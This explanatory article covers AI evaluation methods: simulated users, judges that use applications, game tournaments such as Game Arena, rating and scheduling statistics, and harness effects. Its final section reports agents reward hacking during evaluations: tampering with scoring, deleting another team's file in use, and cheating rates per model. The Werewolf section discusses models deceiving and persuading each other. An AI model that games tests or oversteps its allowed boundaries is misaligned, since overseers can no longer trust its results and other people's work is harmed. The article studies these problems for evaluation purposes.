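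Much office work has no end state that a program can recognise, so some tests combine the two methods. In APEX-Agents-AA, which simulates work in banking, consulting and law, a judge applies a list of criteria to the model's answer and to a record of every file that changed, so it can see what the model did as well as what it reported.

### Simulated users

A test of customer service work also needs a customer. Paying people to play that role thousands of times would bring back the cost that these tests are meant to avoid, so a second language model usually does it. It receives a description of the customer's problem and answers questions from the model being tested.

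In τ²-Bench Telecom, a test by the customer-service company Sierra, the simulated customer can also change settings on a simulated phone. For example, the customer's mobile data might not be working, and the agent has to find the fault and explain which settings to change. A program then checks whether the data works. Artificial Analysis ran the test's 114 tasks three times per model and always used the same version of Qwen3 235B as the customer, so that a change in the customer couldn't affect the ranking. In June 2026 it switched to a banking test from the same series.

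An agent can fail because the simulated customer misunderstood a clear instruction. If this ruins one conversation in ten regardless of the agent, scores of 80% and 70% fall to 72% and 63%, which narrows the gap but keeps the order. Simulated customers with unrealistic patience are a bigger problem because they can change the order. Suppose agent A solves 90% of problems by asking twenty questions, and agent B solves 80% by asking five. A ranks first if the simulated customer answers everything. If 30% of real customers would give up on A partway through but none would give up on B, A would solve only 63% of problems and B would rank first.

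Votes from real people give some indication of what fixed tests leave out. *Computer Agent Arena* collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate a computer, including votes on ambiguous and open-ended requests. The votes ranked some agents in the opposite order from fixed benchmarks. Correctness influenced the votes most. Among agents that completed tasks about equally well, people preferred those that interacted with them and corrected their own mistakes.

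This is only indirect evidence about simulated users, because the tasks and the measure of success also differed from those of the benchmarks. To isolate the effect of simulation, a study would have to test the same agents on the same tasks with both real and simulated customers. Until an evaluator has done this for a particular test, the test's ranking shows only which agent works best with that simulated customer.

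### Judges that use the application

A judge can also inspect a product by using it. Suppose two models each build a restaurant booking website. A judge that reads the code or looks at a screenshot may prefer the more attractive site and miss that its booking button does nothing. An agent that tries to book a table will find out at once. Unlike an end-state check, this method doesn't require anyone to write a test for each website in advance.

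In November 2026, Arena published a study of this method, which it calls Interaction-as-a-Judge. Agents that can operate a computer used applications before judging them. Arena found that this improved the evaluations and could also help build better applications, for instance through inference-time scaling. This technique uses more computation on a request, for example by generating several versions of an application and keeping the one the judge rates highest. Arena reports that inference-time scaling brought an improvement from 55.4% to 75.5%, but its summary doesn't define the percentages.

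Arena also trained a model using only rewards from an agent's use of the applications, and the model gained 50 Arena points. A 50-point lead means a 57% chance of winning. If the points come from human votes, as Arena's ratings normally do, the result is good evidence that the agent's judgments are valid, because people preferred the applications the model made after training on them.

*AJ-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, supports the idea on other kinds of work. It contains 155 tasks in search, data systems and graphical interfaces, with 516 recorded attempts labelled as successes or failures. Judges that could interact with the environment scored about 13 percentage points higher than ordinary judges on F1, a measure that penalises both missed successes and failures marked as successes.

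Such a judge is limited by its own skill. If it can't find a menu, it may report that the feature is missing. It may also favour applications that are easy for software to operate, such as those with clearly labelled buttons, over ones that people find pleasant to use. Each verdict also takes more work, since the judge has to go through the application step by step instead of reading it once.

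## How tournaments between models are run and scored

Someone has to write a test for every task scored by an end-state check, whereas a game's existing rules determine the winner for every pair of models.

### The argument for games

In August 2025, Google opened Game Arena on its data-science platform Kaggle to have language models play games against each other. According to the launch post, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, models may remember the answers to fixed tests, and the best scores are clustered near 100%. Human votes avoid both problems but depend on taste. A game has a clear result and gets harder as the opponents improve, so it can continue to test better models without anyone writing new questions.

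Some games, however, can no longer rank models once the models play perfectly. Perfect play in checkers always leads to a draw. In Four in a Row, the player who moves first can always force a win, so two perfect models that took turns to start would win one game each. Language models still have room to improve at chess. Google noted at the launch that specialised programs such as Stockfish would beat every leading language model.

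In *ZeroSumEval*, Khan, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) ran more than 7,000 matches between 13 models across seven games. Three of the games were chess, poker and the bluffing game Liar's Dice. Two others were a debate and a game in which one model tried to make the other reveal a password. In the last two, the models set each other problems, which normally requires someone to check that each problem is sound.

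Khan and colleagues solved this for their mathematics game, MathQuiz, by starting from the answer. A program draws a random whole number up to 1,000 and has one model, the teacher, write a question with that answer. The program then hides the number from the teacher and has it answer its own question. If the teacher gets the original number, the question goes to its opponent, the student. The student wins if it answers correctly or if the teacher fails to produce a valid question. In one example, the number was 439, and the question from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the teacher, was to find the smallest prime above 400 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6 and 5 when divided by 7. Llama 3.1 405B, the student, tried several times and failed.

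Such wins were rare. Students got fewer than 10% of the questions wrong. In PyJail, where a model builds a restricted programming environment for its opponent to escape from, models escaped from their own puzzles less than 2% of the time. The models could play chess and poker, probably because their training data contained many games and analyses. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied for first place overall. All 13 models are now old, and a later experiment in this section found that newer ones set much harder problems.

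### One episode in Game Arena

In an episode of Four in a Row between models A and B, the harness describes the empty board to A, which replies with one of the seven columns. The harness checks that the move is legal, drops A's token to the lowest free cell in that column and passes the new position to B. Play continues until one model has four tokens in a line or the board is full.

Designers have to decide what happens when a model makes an illegal move. Khan and colleagues gave models up to five attempts at a chess move, with feedback after each failure. Llama 3.3 70B still lost a game because it couldn't find a legal reply when a knight attacked its king and rook at the same time. A retry limit therefore affects the ranking, particularly among weaker models.

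Moving first is often an advantage. In Dark Hex, a connection game in which players can't see each other's stones, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games. Game Arena therefore plays such games in pairs, with the same random starting conditions but the seats swapped. If one model wins both games in a pair of Four in a Row games, moving first can't explain the result.

An episode is scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, regardless of its length. In chess, each model makes about 42 moves on average. A poker episode lasts 100 hands and takes about 258 calls to each model, but still produces only one result.

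### Deciding which matches to play

Google originally planned for every pair of models to play more than a hundred matches. This gets expensive as more models are added, and most matches between a very strong model and a very weak one are wasted. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, November 2026) describes the system that now chooses the matches.

The system treats each game separately. About every four minutes, it fits a Bradley–Terry model to the finished episodes and calculates, for each pair that has met, how confident it can be about which model is stronger:

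confidence = Φ(|a − b| / s)

Here a and b are the fitted strengths, and s is the standard error of the difference between them. Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the given value. The standard error comes from the uncertainty of both strengths and from how far their errors move together:

s² = variance of a + variance of b − 2 × covariance of a and b

When two models have equal fitted strengths, the confidence that either one is stronger is 0.5. If one leads by 72 Elo points with a standard error of 35, its lead is 2.06 standard errors and the confidence that it is stronger is 0.98. Results against other opponents also reduce the standard error, so the order of two models can become clear after few direct matches.

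Each pair starts with a target number of episodes, T, for each order of seats. The system reduces it according to

new target = (1 − x³) · T, rounded down, with x = (confidence − 0.95) / 0.05

Up to a confidence of 0.95, x counts as zero, so the target stays the same. At 0.98, x is 0.6 and x³ is 0.216, so a target of 100 becomes 78. The target is 93 at 0.97, 48 at 0.99 and zero at 1. If the target is 78 and 60 episodes have already been played or started, the system adds 18 more. If later results lower the confidence, the target rises and play resumes. A new model starts with a confidence of 0.5 against every other model, so it gets the full target.

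The confidence is not a true probability. At any single check, luck alone would put two equally strong models above 0.95 about 10% of the time, and the system checks repeatedly. The cubic rule limits the harm because it cuts very little until confidence is close to 1. In simulated tournaments with known strengths, pairs above 0.95 were in the right order 99.87% of the time.

### One rating from ten games

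The overall ranking comes from a single Bradley–Terry fit to all ten games. Games with many episodes would otherwise dominate the ranking, so Plomecka and colleagues weight each result by one divided by the number of results in its game, which gives every game the same total weight. There are 29,932 poker results and 8,838 chess results, so one chess result counts about 3.4 times as much as one poker result.

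A program uses a method called the bootstrap to estimate how much of a rating is luck. It draws a new set of episodes at random from the real ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and fits the ratings again. Each new set has the same number of episodes as the original for every combination of game, pair of models and seat order. The program does this 500 times, and the middle 95% of a model's ratings form its confidence interval.

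The intervals are about 14 Elo points wide on average. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points and an interval from 416 to 432, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356. The data separate 691 of the 741 pairs of models, but only 11 of the 38 adjacent pairs in the ranking. Six other ways of combining the games gave similar rankings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.92 to 0.95 against the published one.

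Two tournaments with different schedules may give the same models different ratings, even if the models play the same way in both. In one simulation, Plomecka and colleagues removed each model and entered it again as if it were new. The three top models ended 61 to 71 points below their real ratings, and random error did not explain the gap. A model's lead over an opponent differs from game to game, so a single strength value can't fit all ten games, and the rating depends on the mix of close and one-sided matches. The simulated system stopped most one-sided pairs after two episodes, while the real one had played about seven.

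### Scale and cost

Thirty-nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had played 147,015 episodes by 11 November 2026. Playing every scheduled pair up to its maximum would have taken 384,200 episodes. At the companies' list prices, the episodes cost $1.438 million instead of $3.807 million, a saving of 62%.

| Game | Maximum per pair | Episodes played | Episodes saved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
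| Chess | 40 | 8,838 | 69% | $73,000 |
| Checkers | 40 | 9,470 | 67% | $58,000 |
| Four in a Row | 80 | 15,256 | 73% | $55,000 |
| Dots and Boxes | 40 | 12,020 | 58% | $85,000 |
| Lines of Action | 40 | 9,928 | 65% | $66,000 |
| Poker | 200 | 29,932 | 60% | $1,042,000 |
| Dark Hex | 40 | 12,314 | 57% | $10,000 |
| Bargaining | 80 | 28,326 | 50% | $16,000 |
| Word Association | 40 | 9,612 | 61% | $7,000 |
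| Coin Game | 40 | 11,319 | 60% | $26,000 |

The savings came from unevenly matched models. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 96% of their maximum, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 16%. Poker accounted for nearly three quarters of the spending but only a tenth of the weight in the ranking.

Adding 16 models to the original 23 cost about $639,000, or $40,000 per model. Poker accounted for 64% of that sum, though only five of the 16 played it. Judged rankings cost far less. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators could assess another system for about $10.

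### An accounting error in the team games

Two of the ten games have teams. In Word Association, one copy of a model gives clues and another guesses the words. In the Coin Game, two copies collect coins without talking. The scheduling software compared each member of one team with each member of the other, so it recorded every episode as four results instead of one.

Counting a result four times adds no information, but it roughly halves the calculated standard error. For example, a lead of 1.2 standard errors gives a confidence of 0.885, which is too low to reduce the target of 20 episodes. With the duplicates, the same lead appears to be 2.4 standard errors, so the confidence rises to 0.992 and the target falls to 8. The system therefore stopped some team matches too early. When Plomecka and colleagues counted each episode once, confidence fell below 0.95 for 38 of 624 Word Association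 pairs and 55 of 708 Coin Game pairs.

The ranking counted each team episode once, so the error affected how much evidence the system collected, not its weight. It also slightly inflated the reported savings. The other eight games saved 61.9% of episodes. If every scheduled pair in the team games had played to its maximum, the total saving would still have been 53% of episodes and 61% of the cost. The cost saving is higher because team games are cheap to run.

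### Checking the schedule against a full chess tournament

The 62% saving depends on the maximum that Game Arena set for each pair, which it chose for practical reasons rather than calculated. With lower maximums, uniform play would also have used fewer episodes. A more useful comparison is how well the system and uniform play rank models with the same number of episodes.

Plomecka and colleagues tested the scheduling software on records from an earlier chess tournament, a round-robin in which 18 models played 6,120 episodes, 40 for each of the 153 pairs. Whenever the software scheduled a match, they gave it a recorded result. They repeated this 200 times with the results in different orders. On average, the software stopped after 1,462 episodes, or 24% of the tournament.

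| Compared with the full tournament | Chosen matches | Uniform play, same number |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.978 | 0.959 |
| Pairs in a different order | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Same five models at the top | 100% of runs | 54.5% of runs |
| Typical error in rating | 36 points | 34 points |

Uniform play needed 60% of the tournament to reach the same tau. The gain came from close pairs, and the ratings themselves were no more accurate. The system also put the wrong model in first place in 77.5% of runs, compared with 47% for uniform play. But the top two models were 7 points apart in the full tournament, with an uncertainty of about 60 points either way, so nobody knows which was better.

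This is good evidence that choosing matches is worthwhile in chess. Plomecka and colleagues have not run the same check on the other nine games, where playing every scheduled pair to its maximum would cost about $2.2 million more.

### Other ways to choose matches and rank models

Lanctot and colleagues call this kind of problem active evaluation. In each round, a method picks a task and two competitors, receives their scores and produces a new ranking. The method is judged by the average error of its rankings across all rounds, so it does better if it gets close to the correct order early.

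Of the 17 methods tested, 12 draw the two competitors at random and differ mainly in how they turn results into a ranking, although one of them also chooses its tasks. Soft Condorcet Optimization, a newer method than Elo, looks for ratings whose order contradicts as few of the recorded results as possible. It was about as good as Elo on simulated data and better on the Atari games, where its average error was 0.008, compared with 0.011 for Elo.

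BasicUCB, a method that did choose its competitors, gave more turns to those with high average scores or few results so far. It worked well on simulated data but had an error of 0.074 on Atari. Simply averaging scores was among the best methods on simulated data but had the largest error on Atari, 0.26, which suggests that much of the error there came from combining scores from different games. Game Arena avoids this problem by using only wins, draws and losses, and it schedules matches between closely matched models instead of favoring apparent leaders.

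Lanctot and colleagues hoped that someone would try choosing comparisons by their confidence intervals, and Game Arena's system is close to that. But Plomecka and colleagues compared it only with uniform play, so we don't know how it compares with the other methods. It also can't move effort from one game to another, as active evaluation can. Poker costs about $35 an episode and Bargaining about 56 cents, so moving effort between games could matter more than choosing which pairs of models play.

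### Models that set puzzles for each other

In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), language models duel by solving their rival's puzzles and posing ones the rival can't solve, as mathematicians did in sixteenth-century Italy to win fame. Each puzzle is a short program, a function that returns true or false, and a solution is any input that makes it return true. For example, if a function returns true for whole numbers whose square ends in 444, then 38 is a solution. Running the function shows whether an answer is right, so the duel needs no judge.

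The models take turns setting a puzzle, and the setter must supply a solution. If that solution is wrong, the opponent scores a point. If it is right and the opponent fails to solve the puzzle, the setter scores a point. If both solve it, neither scores. The model with more points after 14 rounds wins.

Eighteen models played 918 duels at a total cost of about $2,400. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, and 0.84 with the reasoning test ARC-AGI. The rankings from three repetitions of the whole tournament agreed at 0.95, so chance explains little of the difference between the tournament ranking and the two benchmarks.

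Setting puzzles was much harder than solving them. Opponents solved 56% of the puzzles, and in another 28% the setter's own solution was wrong. GPT-5.4 stumped its opponent in 60% of its turns, far more often than any model did in MathQuiz. GPT-5.5 was second with 38%. Since a solved puzzle earns no points, the ranking depends largely on skill at setting puzzles. For example, GPT-5.5 with little reasoning was the fifth-best solver but ranked 14th of 18 overall.

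Few valid puzzles were impossible to solve, although the rules might seem to favour ones that are easy to make and hopeless to solve, such as recovering a secret text from its scrambled form. About half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved cryptography, but for 95% of all valid puzzles, either the opponent found a solution or the setter found one again without its notes.

### Programs that compete in a model's place

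In *CodeClash* (2025), each model writes a program to play the game for it, and the contest between the programs decides each round. Between rounds, the models can edit their code, and they have to work out for themselves what to improve and whether to write tests or keep notes.

Across 1,680 tournaments, models' programs became less and less like their own earlier versions, even against the same opponent. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, won no rounds against a program by a human expert. Several generations of models have appeared since then, so the gap may have closed. Including a human expert's program is still useful, because a tournament among models alone would have ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 first without showing how far it was from expert work.

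### Board games for three players

*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ten modern strategy board games, including Splendor, Carcassonne and Ark Nova. Players build up resources over a long game and compete for the same cards or spaces. A program enforces the rules and counts the points. Three-player matches have no single loser, so the researchers split each match into pairs, counting first place as a win over both other players and second place as a win over third.

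Twelve combinations of a model and a harness played 480 matches. A ranking from nine of the games put 84% of pairs in the same order as the tenth game did, with an average tau of 0.66. Combinations that did well in some games therefore tended to do well in others, but with many exceptions. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra outranked an average of 75% of its opponents in Century, Brass and Ark Nova, but 37% in Azul, Harmonies and Carcassonne.

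A model's ranking could depend as much on the harness as on the game. In a separate experiment with fixed starting positions and opponents, Qwen3.8-Max outranked 33% of its opponents in Splendor when it used a harness called OpenCode, and 92% when it used Qwen Code, which is made by the model's own developer. It did better with Qwen Code from all six starting positions, but that is a small sample, and the result was not significant after correction for the experiment's four comparisons. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a reason to repeat the test.

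### Research agents ranked by measured results

A tournament can use research tasks instead of games. In *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the competitors are harnesses that direct a language model's research. They all start from the same program for training a small language model and try to make it more efficient. The nine targets include fewer parameters, less memory and faster answers. A result only counts if the trained model still predicts text well enough and stays within limits on other resources, so a harness can't save memory by ruining the model. The lowest qualifying measurement wins. Each harness gets up to 100 experiments per target, and the Elo ratings come from pairwise comparisons on the nine targets.

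The simplest language-model harness, which changes one thing at a time and keeps what works, came second both with Claude Opus 5 and with GPT-6 Astra. It beat several elaborate systems that use teams of agents or trees of hypotheses. AutoScientists, which uses a team of agents, came first with Opus 5 but fifth of six with GPT-6 Astra.

The order at the top is uncertain, because each pair of harnesses is compared only nine times. With Opus 5, AutoScientists beat the simple search on six targets and lost on three, which could easily be luck. Elo scores also don't reflect the size of a win. The simple search cut the memory needed per request to 1 kibibyte, compared with 58 for AutoScientists, but that win counted the same as AutoScientists' 8% lead in the number of parameters.

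## What does a game rating measure?

A tournament rating depends on two claims: that the software named the right winner of each episode, and that winning takes an ability that is useful outside the game. The game's rules mostly settle who won, but showing that the ability is useful elsewhere takes evidence from outside the tournament, however many episodes the models play.

### What counts as a win

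A model's rating depends partly on how its games are scored. In *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), 12 models played more than 40,000 matches of betting games with cards. A program generated the 50 games, so no model could have memorised how to play them. The main ratings are based on how many chips each model won. Counting only who won each match, as Game Arena does, gave a somewhat different order (rank correlation 0.77). A model that wins many small pots and loses a few large ones does better when only wins are counted.

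The choice matters most when a game isn't purely a contest. In Game Arena's Bargaining, two models divide books, hats and basketballs, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other. If they don't reach a deal, both get nothing. Plomecka and colleagues turn each episode into a win, a draw or a loss. If the model with the higher payoff wins, a deal worth 8 points to one model and 9 to the other is a loss for the first. No deal is a draw, even though someone using the first model to negotiate would prefer the 8 points.

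Ratings are also relative. Game Arena's chess ranking sets the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at zero, and Gemini 4 Carbon's 1,648 points are its lead over that model. This score does not mean that Carbon would play evenly with a human rated 1,648. Games with a known solution provide an absolute standard. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of their games exactly and had ten models play against perfect opponents. The five leading models broke even, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

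### Ten games and one rating

The table shows where the top five models in Game Arena's overall ranking placed in each game. Poker had 28 models, Word Association 37 and the other games 39.

| Game | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Chess | 1 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Checkers | 1 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
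| Four in a Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Dots and Boxes | 39 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Lines of Action | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Dark Hex | 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 | 3 |
| Coin Game | 2 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| Bargaining | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Word Association | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Poker | – | – | – | 1 | 3 |

The overall rating is a fair average of the ten games, but it predicts results in individual games poorly. Carbon's overall rating is 68 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2's, and that gap predicts that Carbon will win 60% of their episodes. Their chess ratings alone predict 87%, and their Dots and Boxes ratings predict less than 1%.

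Carbon may have finished last in Dots and Boxes because of the length or format of its replies. It wrote 46,326 tokens a turn, more than in any other game. Weak planning seems a less likely cause, because it would also have hurt Carbon in checkers and Lines of Action. If the replies were the problem, the result reflects how the model and the software worked together more than how well the model understands the game.

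The previous section mentioned six other ways of combining the games, such as averaging each model's win rates or averaging its ranks. None of them moved a model by more than five places. The same four models stayed on top under five of the six, and also when any single game was left out. This agreement shows that the formula matters little, but not that these are the right games to use, because every alternative used results from the same ten games.

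### Google as organiser and competitor

Google runs Game Arena, and Google's models hold the first two places. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) calls the platform independent, but Kelly works for Google DeepMind. In February 2026, Gemini models also held the top two places in chess and Werewolf, a game of persuasion.

Google can't easily favour its models in the scoring, because anyone can check whether a position is checkmate. It can still influence the ranking by choosing the games, the harness and the weight of each game. Six of the top seven models in chess are Google's, compared with three of the top seven overall, so a ranking with more chess-like games would favour Google more. The published results show its best model, Carbon, in last place in Dots and Boxes, which at least suggests that Google did not drop the games Carbon lost.

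Kaggle publishes the episodes as datasets, which Plomecka and colleagues last updated on 11 November for nine games and on 8 October for poker. They also describe the rating calculation in enough detail to repeat it. Outsiders can therefore confirm who won each episode, recalculate the ratings and try other weights. To learn how a model would have done with another harness, they would have to pay for new episodes.

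### Skill profiles

Plomecka and colleagues also break down the results by six skills: planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, social reasoning and language. Fifteen AI researchers rated how much each game requires each skill, on a scale from 0 to 5. The raters study games or play them keenly, and did not work on the paper. Chess got 4.93 for planning, poker 4.93 for uncertainty and Word Association 4.56 for language.

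A model's score for a skill is an average of its results in the games, weighted by these ratings. For example, doing well at chess counts about four times as much towards the planning score as doing equally well at Word Association, which is rated 1.22 for planning. The scores are then rescaled so that the best model on each skill gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.745, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They skipped games they didn't know, so only three people rated Lines of Action and the Coin Game, and four rated Dark Hex. Agreement was weak on Dark Hex (0.34) and the Coin Game (0.44).

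A bigger problem is that the games can't separate some of the skills. Games rated high for planning were also rated high for tactics (the correlation across the ten games is 0.92), so the two skills have nearly the same weights and will give nearly the same scores, whatever the models can do. The language score relies too much on one game, Word Association, which makes up 69% of its weight. Claude Opus 5 has no results in that game, so its language score comes almost entirely from bargaining and poker.

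Plomecka and colleagues illustrate the profiles with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly equal overall ratings in an earlier release. Opus 5 scores higher on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning. It won 54 episodes against Sol, drew one and lost 13 across checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action. Sol scores higher on the other three skills and won 118 of their 200 poker episodes.

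But Opus 5 lost all eight of their chess games and ranks 26th in chess, the game the raters thought demanded the most planning. If one planning skill explained its success in the other board games, it should have helped in chess too. Another possible explanation is how much each model reasons. In seven of the nine games they both played, the model that wrote more reasoning per turn also won more often. Sol wrote about twice as much as Opus 5 in poker and bargaining, while Opus 5 wrote two to three times as much as Sol in most of the board games. A profile may therefore show in which games a model reasons longer, and its user might be able to change that with a setting.

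### Predicting other results

The best evidence that game ratings carry over to new games comes from GENSTRAT. Shadarevian and colleagues used the ratings from their 50 games to predict the models' strength in ten new ones. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results. The correlation was 0.83 for ten generated games without betting.

They then built six quite different games: three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation. Across ten models, the original ratings correlated with the results at 0.66 to 0.88 for single games and 0.95 for all six together. General ability could explain this, since a better model tends to do everything better, so the researchers controlled for each model's text rating on Arena. The correlation was still 0.90. With only ten models this estimate is imprecise, but its confidence interval, 0.34 to 1.00, excludes zero.

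The test was easier in one respect because the models ranged widely in ability, from GPT-6 Astra to the much older and weaker Llama 3.3 70B. The original ratings did not clearly separate the top six. All the new games ran on the same software. The results are good evidence that a rating from many games measures general skill at strategy games, but they don't show that this skill helps with other tasks, such as drafting a contract.

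Six of the models also appear in Game Arena. Leaving out two pairs with equal GENSTRAT scores, the two rankings agree on nine of 13 pairs. Three of the four disagreements involve GPT-5.4, which is second in GENSTRAT but fifth of the six in Game Arena. The models' GENSTRAT scores are so close that chance could explain most of these disagreements.

Comparisons with tests other than games are less consistent. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) compared a ranking from eight two-player games with nine existing benchmarks and found no correlation higher than 0.66. The paper concludes that the games measure something distinct, but a low correlation would also result if they measured something of little use elsewhere. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need another result that the games predict and the benchmarks don't. The ranking from Henniger and Poesia's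 puzzle duels matched the reasoning test ARC-AGI more closely.

Leaderboards from November and December 2026 allow a rough comparison of game ratings with votes and judges' assessments. Gemini 4 Carbon led both Game Arena and Arena's vote-based text ranking. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase, where judges assess simulated office work, but was only 21st in Game Arena.

One model is too few to show how closely two rankings agree, and the conditions also differed. Several of the leading models in office work are missing from Game Arena. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also reasoned briefly in the games, where its turns cost about 1.8 cents each, compared with 27.7 cents for Carbon. More reasoning tends to help. When Shadarevian and colleagues gave four models a larger reasoning budget, all four won more chips against the same opponents on the same deals, though the gain was statistically significant for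 only one.

### How much of the rating belongs to the harness

In September 2026, Game Arena retested eight of its models with an updated harness. The models had not changed, but all eight ratings rose, by 21 to 101 points and an average of 66. A model rated 66 points above its opponent has a 59% chance of winning. The ratings of the 15 models that Game Arena did not retest changed by between −27 and +19 points, so new opponents explain only a small part of the rise.

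The update reversed the order of 34 of the 253 pairs among the 23 original models and moved one model eight places. Among the 15 models that were not retested, it reversed only two of 105 pairs. Five of the eight retested models were Anthropic's, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most. The earlier ranking had therefore underrated these models by more than its confidence intervals allowed for, because the intervals cover only chance variation between episodes, not the effect of the harness.

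The effect can be larger, as on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which a model has to work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games. Mowshowitz (November 2026), quoting ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. Astra therefore ranks below Fable if both use the standard setup, but above it if each company reports its best score.

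Both of Astra's scores can be valid. The standard setup shows how models perform under the same conditions, and the adapted one shows what a customer could get from Astra with OpenAI's software. A ranking is misleading only if it mixes scores from the two setups.

Even for a single game such as chess, the rules of testing can differ widely. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta et al., 2026) surveyed 13 papers on language models that play chess. Only five estimated a rating, and no two of these used the same combination of rating system, type of opponent and number of games. One model's rating was based on about 150 games against people online, while others were based on hundreds or thousands of games against programs. A rating of 1,500 in one paper therefore can't be compared with 1,500 in another.

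A model's rating depends partly on how the game handles illegal moves. Game Arena doesn't give models a list of legal moves in chess, and a model forfeits the game if it fails four times to give a legal move in one position. Frisoni and colleagues end the game at the first illegal move. They also tested five small chess models with software that let them choose only legal moves. According to the paper's table, this raised the average score against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish from 64% to 77%, counting a draw as half a win, which is a gain of about 110 Elo points. The paper's text gives smaller gains, of 7.3% to 11.2%.

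The right rule depends on the purpose. Someone studying whether a model has learned the rules of chess should count illegal moves, while someone studying its strategy should probably prevent them.

### When persuasion decides the game

Werewolf has clear rules, but other models' opinions help decide who wins. A few players are secretly werewolves, and the rest are villagers. The players discuss their suspicions and vote to remove someone. The villagers win if they find all the werewolves in time. Game Arena added Werewolf in February 2026, but it is not one of the ten games in the overall ranking.

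A program can count the votes without error, but each vote is a model's judgment of what the other players said, so the players can have the same faults as model judges. If models tend to trust confident or flattering statements, as some judges do, a werewolf that talks this way will survive longer. Models could also find players from their own family more convincing. The rating would then measure how well a model persuades other models, which might differ from how well it persuades people. Researchers could test this directly by having people play some of the seats.

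A villager's result also depends on its teammates. It can identify the werewolf correctly and still lose because the others vote for someone else. Playing many episodes with different teammates averages out this luck, but doesn't remove a bias that most players share.

Lying well is part of winning as a werewolf. Kelly argues that this makes the game useful for safety research, since it tests how well a model can deceive and whether it can detect manipulation, without harming anyone. Both abilities are worth measuring, but a single rating mixes them. Suppose model A wins 70% of its games as a villager and 50% as a werewolf, while model B does the reverse. If they play both roles equally often, each wins 60% overall. A company that wants an assistant to spot fraud should choose A, but it can only know this if the ranking reports each role separately.

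A low rating as a werewolf is also ambiguous, because the model may be bad at lying or able but reluctant to lie. A high rating does not show that a model is dishonest in ordinary use, since all Werewolf players expect the werewolves to lie. Only observing the model in ordinary use would show whether it deceives people there.

Bluffing in card games is a simpler form of deception, and whether it works depends on the opponent. In a three-card game in GENSTRAT, both players know who holds the queen. GPT-6 Astra calculated that in perfect play a player with the jack should bluff nine times out of 13. But Llama 3.3 70B called every bet when it held the queen, so Astra lost six chips with each bluff. Astra did worse than average in this game, although it ranked first overall. A bluff that is correct against a perfect opponent can lose against one that never folds, so a rating describes how well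 a model plays against the particular models in the tournament.

### Winning by cheating

Some agents reach the required result in a way that the task forbids, which researchers call reward hacking. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, measured how often 20 models do this on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts as reward hacking tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and overstepping a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

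Gray Swan's figures are the average share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences this large could easily change a ranking. Suppose model A solves 60% of tasks honestly and cheats successfully on 30% of the rest, while model B solves 68% and never cheats. If nobody notices the cheating, the software records that A reached the goal in 72% of tasks, and A ranks first even though B is better at the work.

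The UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). It warned that a model can seem to have an ability when it has exploited the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a set of cybersecurity tests cheated, with GPT-5.4 at 14.1%.

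Such rates can be too low, because they count only the cheating that testers detect. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case that its software flagged in past tests of agents, but says it may have missed others. It also expects cheating to become a greater threat to evaluations if more capable models find new ways to cheat. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) relays the warning in the title, but cheating rates on ordinary tasks alone can't show how a model behaves when more is at stake.

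Board games leave less room for cheating than most tests of agents, because a model can only send a move, which the harness checks. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most in the table above, but that is no reason to doubt its seventh place in Game Arena. The risk is greater in tournaments where models write programs or run experiments, because they can change files and may find a way to affect the measurement. Organisers can keep the scoring software out of the models' reach, inspect the records of surprising wins, and count a win by cheating as a loss.
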